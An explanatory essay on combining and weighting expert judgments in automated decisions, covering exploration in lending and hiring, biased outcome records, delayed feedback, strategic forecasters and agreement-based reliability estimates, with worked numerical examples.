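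A program that reacts quickly to outcomes can make the managers' mistake. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020) shows that even unprejudiced firms can permanently underestimate a minority group after a few unlucky hires. A simple average wouldn't overreact to bad luck, but it would keep Ned and Omar's prejudice.

### What exploration costs, and who pays

The lender can uncover the prejudice by lending to some of the people it would normally refuse. Suppose it lends to 20 of the 100 southerners, chosen at random. About 16 repay and four default. Each of the 20 represents five southerners, so the program counts each outcome five times, which is the importance weighting that EXP4 uses. Mia's estimated score is then 80 + 5 × 16, or 160 out of 200, and Ned's and Omar's are each 80 + 5 × 4, or 100, which match their true scores.

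The four defaults cost the lender money and also hurt the borrowers. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) notes that a default lowers a person's credit score much more than a refused application does. If only 30 of the 100 southerners had been able to repay, about 14 of the 20 would have defaulted. Not exploring also hurts people, because the 80 southerners who would have repaid can't get a loan. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) studies how to divide the burden of exploring fairly between groups. One of its examples is a drug whose best dose varies up to tenfold between patients, and a wrong dose can do serious harm.

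Exploration looks much more attractive in hiring, where the burden on the person is an interview. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, used a large US company's records to compare its recruiters with two algorithms. One chose the applicants with the best predicted chance of being hired. The other, a UCB algorithm, gave extra credit to applicants whose prospects were uncertain.

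| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic interviewees | Interviewees eventually hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Algorithm without exploration | 4.2% | 32% |
| Algorithm with exploration | 24.3% | 27% |

The exploring algorithm's hiring rate was five percentage points lower than the other algorithm's, and both did far better than the recruiters. But the company didn't use either algorithm, so Li and colleagues estimated how applicants would have done from similar applicants whom the recruiters did interview. They argue that this is reasonable because recruiters saw little beyond the résumés, which the algorithms also had.

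Sometimes a decision-maker can avoid deliberate exploration. Lakkaraju and colleagues use the records of lenient judges, which include outcomes for people whom stricter judges would have jailed. A randomised trial can also compare two methods, as D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a commentary on work by Ben-Michael and colleagues. For example, the lender could assign 1,000 applicants at random to a simple average and another 1,000 to learned weights.

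| Method | Repaid | Defaulted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 540 | 60 | 400 |
| Learned weights | 620 | 80 | 300 |

Because applicants were assigned at random, both groups contain about the same number of people who would repay. The learned weights led to 80 more repaid loans, so they must have refused about 80 fewer people who would have repaid. They also approved 20 more people who didn't repay, so they made about 60 fewer mistakes in total. The lender can work this out without knowing whether any particular refused applicant would have repaid. But the trial can't reveal a prejudice that both methods act on, because neither method would lend to the people it affects.

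When nobody acted on a person's advice, the lender can calculate only a range for how often that person was right. The lender could easily check Mia's stricter suggestions against existing loans, but she also wanted to lend to 100 southerners whom the lender refused. She was right about 40 per cent of all applicants if all 100 would have defaulted, and about 90 per cent if they all would have repaid.

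Another approach is to predict the missing outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that simple versions of this don't guarantee fair treatment. In partly simulated tests, its method, which accounts for prediction errors, did about as well as a program given every outcome.

### When the record itself is biased

Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but they can usually observe only who is arrested again. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that US police concentrate on poorer neighbourhoods, which biases crime data against Black people. Medical records have a similar problem, because patients with poor access to care are less likely to be diagnosed.

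Suppose 40 per cent of defendants reoffend in each of two districts. Police arrest three-quarters of the reoffenders in the heavily policed district and one-quarter in the other, so the rearrest rates are 30 and 10 per cent. Rosa correctly gives every defendant a 40 per cent risk of reoffending. Sam believes the heavily policed district is three times as dangerous.

| | Heavily policed district | Other district | Squared error, judged by arrests | Squared error, judged by crimes |
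|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 40% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Sam | 30% | 10% | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Simple average | 35% | 25% | 0.16 | 0.25 |

A program that learns from arrests will eventually give Sam all the weight, and more data will only reinforce that error. The simple average is safer in this case because it ignores the arrests, and its gap between districts is half of Sam's. But the average would be nearly as biased as Sam if most of the panel agreed with him.

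Local weights can make predictions worse when outcomes are biased. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that including where people live in a program's data can improve its predictions of arrests but worsen its predictions of crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. Police there catch more of the crimes people commit, so that person has probably committed fewer. The program correctly predicts that this person is more likely to be arrested again, but a court that reads the prediction as a risk of crime would rank the two people in the wrong order. An expertise tree that split cases by neighbourhood could lead to the same mistake.

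A program can bias the record it learns from. Ensign (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved that software that sends police where they have found crime before can keep sending them to the same areas regardless of the true crime rates. Including crimes that residents report weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

A learner can correct a known kind of bias, but only slowly. *The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback* (Gaucher, Carpentier and Giraud, 2022) studies feedback that is too high by a fixed amount for one group and too low by the same amount for the other. Suppose the best candidate from the disadvantaged group is worth 0.6, the best from the other group is worth 0.5, and the bias is 0.1 in each direction. The learner then sees 0.5 for the better candidate and 0.6 for the worse one. Without a correction, it picks the worse candidate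 and loses 0.1 in every round.

To measure the bias, the learner may have to try options already known to be poor, because the good ones don't always allow a fair comparison between groups. Worst-case regret therefore grows with *T*^(2/3) instead of √*T*, where *T* is the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, that is about 464 instead of 100 after 10,000 rounds.

The correction also assumes that candidates with the same qualifications are equally good, whichever group they belong to. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* points out that without some such assumption, the records can't show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased measurement. The better remedy is to use a better outcome measure. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research in which programs trained on patients' health needs, instead of the cost of their care, were more accurate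 and treated racial groups more equally.

### Late outcomes

When outcomes arrive late, a program makes many decisions with out-of-date weights. Suppose each outcome arrives after nine further decisions. A simple remedy in *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits* (2016) is to run ten copies of the learner in rotation, so that each copy receives the outcome of its last decision before it makes another. Each copy learns from a tenth of the cases, and the bound on total regret rises by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The paper also derives a better bound for a different method.

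If a few outcomes arrive extremely late, the program can ignore them. *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) describes methods that skip such rounds, and each skipped round adds at most one to the regret bound.

Skipping cases with missing outcomes is risky when bad outcomes arrive sooner than good ones. Suppose that of 100 three-year loans, 20 default in the first year and the other 80 are fully repaid at the end of the third. After two years, the record contains 20 defaults and no completed repayments, so an officer who wanted to refuse every loan appears to have been right every time. A program that ignored outcomes arriving after two years would never correct this error. It should use a simple average until every loan in a batch has either defaulted or been repaid.

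### Experts who come, go or change

When an expert is absent, a program that uses exponential weights can set that person's weight aside and rescale the others. In the headline example, Ana and Dev have weights of 0.35 each, and Ben and Carla have 0.15 each. Without Ana, Dev's weight rises to 0.54 and Ben's and Carla's rise to 0.23 each. When Ana returns, she gets her old weight back. A newcomer can start with an equal weight, such as one-sixth in a group of six.

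Weights that account for shared mistakes are harder to adjust when the group changes. Gus's negative weight was useful only because it corrected Fay's forecasts, so it makes no sense when Fay is away. The program has to recalculate everyone's weight from the squared errors and covariances of the people present, and a newcomer has no covariances yet. If people rarely stay long enough to build a record, a simple average or one shared weight for similar people is safer.

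Experts who stay may get better or worse. Under the rule that doubles an expert's weight after each correct answer, someone who has been right 30 more times than a colleague has about a billion times the colleague's weight. If the two then swap abilities completely, the colleague needs 30 headlines to catch up. A standard remedy is to redistribute a small part of the total weight equally after every round. If the program shares out 1 per cent among five experts, nobody's weight falls below 0.2 per cent, so a newly reliable expert can overtake the previous leader in fewer than ten headlines.

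Another remedy is to drop old cases, but the weights are then always based on a short record, so they stay noisy however long the program runs. When experts change faster than a program can estimate their weights, equal weights are more accurate.

Exploration also matters here, because a program can't detect improvement in people it no longer tries. Li and colleagues extended their hiring study by simulating changes in applicants' prospects, and the algorithms that included exploration learned about the changes more effectively than those that didn't.

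### Can experts game their weights?

A high weight brings influence, and sometimes money or status, so experts may report whatever raises their weight. Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event has a 60 per cent chance, and the one with the smallest error tops a leaderboard. If nine report 0.6 and one reports 1, the exaggerator has a 60 per cent chance of winning. If that person had also reported 0.6, all ten would have shared first place. But the exaggerator's expected squared error is 0.40, compared with 0.24 for the others. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) warns that pollsters may take such risks to climb the rankings.

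*No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) shows that a standard method of updating weights gives experts a reason to misreport even without a leaderboard. The method reduces each expert's weight in proportion to their squared error, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Suppose one of three experts thinks an event has a 50 per cent chance and the other two report zero. If the event happens, the other two lose a lot of weight, so any weight the first expert keeps counts for a larger share of the total. The first expert therefore gains by reporting slightly more than 0.5, which reduces their error in that case. With a learning rate of one-third, the best report is about 0.525, and it raises the expert's expected share of the weight by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

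Freeman and colleagues' solution, called WSU, compares each expert's error with the group's:

new weight = old weight × (1 − *η* × (expert's error − weighted average error))

where *η* is the learning rate. If two experts have equal weights and squared errors of 0.04 and 0.36, and *η* is 0.5, their new weights are 0.54 and 0.46. These already add up to one, so there is no rescaling to exploit. An expert's new weight falls in a straight line as the expert's own error rises, so the way to get the highest expected weight is to have the lowest expected error. With squared error, that means reporting one's real belief.

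With full feedback, WSU's regret bound is of the same order as the usual methods' bounds. With bandit feedback, the corresponding algorithm's bound grows with *T*^(2/3) instead of √*T*. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (Mortazavi and Lin, 2024) proved that this algorithm's regret can grow that fast. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) then showed that other truthful algorithms can achieve the usual √*T* rate.

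Freeman and colleagues tested their algorithms on forecasts of 267 American football games per season from a contest run by the website FiveThirtyEight. WSU did almost exactly as well as the standard method it modifies, although a method designed to exploit squared error beat both. With bandit feedback, the truthful algorithm was only slightly worse than its standard counterpart. But every algorithm received the same forecasts, from people who were competing under FiveThirtyEight's rules. The test therefore shows that truthful updating reduces accuracy only slightly, but not whether people would report more honestly under it.

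WSU makes truthful reporting the best strategy only for experts who look no further ahead than their weight in the next round. For those who plan further ahead, Freeman and colleagues offer an algorithm that holds a lottery after each event, with better odds for more accurate experts, and follows whoever has won most often. It was less accurate than WSU, and they couldn't prove that its regret per round would approach zero. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) has since presented an algorithm that guarantees both truthfulness for these experts and vanishing regret per round.

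None of these guarantees covers someone who wants a particular decision rather than a high weight. A simple average has no weights to compete for, but such a person can still manipulate it. Dev, who rated the headline 0.20, could lower the group's average from 0.476 to 0.436 by reporting 0, though the median would stay the same.

### Weighting by agreement when there are no outcomes

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating how reliable doctors are when nobody knows the right answers. It first treats the majority's answers as correct and uses them to estimate each doctor's error rates. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the more reliable doctors, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

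Agreement can reveal accuracy because, on yes-or-no questions, good judges agree with each other more than bad ones do. If two people are right with probabilities *a* and *b*, whatever the correct answer, and their mistakes are independent, then

2 × (share of answers on which they agree) − 1 = (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1)

Suppose the first and second of three doctors agree on 74 per cent of cases, the first and third on 58 per cent, and the second and third on 56 per cent. The left side is then 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. For the first doctor, (2*a* − 1)² is 0.48 × 0.16/0.12, or 0.64, so *a* is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 and 0.6 for the other two. But doctors who were right 10, 20 and 40 per cent of the time would agree exactly as often, so we have to assume that most of the group is better than chance.

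It also has to assume that people don't make the same mistakes. Suppose five people judge whether headlines are real or altered. 100 headlines have good news about men and 100 have good news about women, and half of each set is real. All five people judge every headline about men correctly. Two also judge every headline about women correctly, but the other three call all of those altered.

| | Agreement with the majority | True accuracy |
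|---|---|---|
| The three prejudiced raters | 100% | 75% |
| The two fair raters | 75% | 100% |

The method ranks the raters in exactly the wrong order, and repeating the steps doesn't change the answers. A majority vote or simple average would label these headlines the same way, but its errors are easier to correct. If one prejudiced rater correctly calls a headline about women real, a majority vote is right by three to two. But if the program estimates the prejudiced raters' accuracy at 95 per cent and the fair ones' at 75 per cent, weighting each vote by the logarithm of the rater's odds of being correct gives 5.9 for "altered" and 5.1 for "real", so the weighted vote is still wrong.

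Such errors are easy to overlook because the majority opinion is often treated as the correct answer. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers who train language software typically take the majority vote of human annotators as the truth. The smile experiment had a similar weakness because it used a fifth rater's answer as the truth.

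Expert agreement can also stand in for outcomes that are missing because of a selective process. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling in missing outcomes where experts consistently make the same decision, if their consistency comes from expertise. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a related method in simulations modelled on a child-abuse hotline, where staff learn what happened only in the cases they investigate. The method did best in every scenario except the one the researchers had identified as its failure mode. In the lender's case, the same approach would record the southerners as defaulters because Ned and Omar both refused them.

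Verifying a few answers can expose a shared prejudice that agreement among the raters would not reveal, however strong it was. If someone checks 20 of the 200 headlines at random, the two fair raters will be right on all 20, and the three prejudiced raters will each be right on an average of 15.
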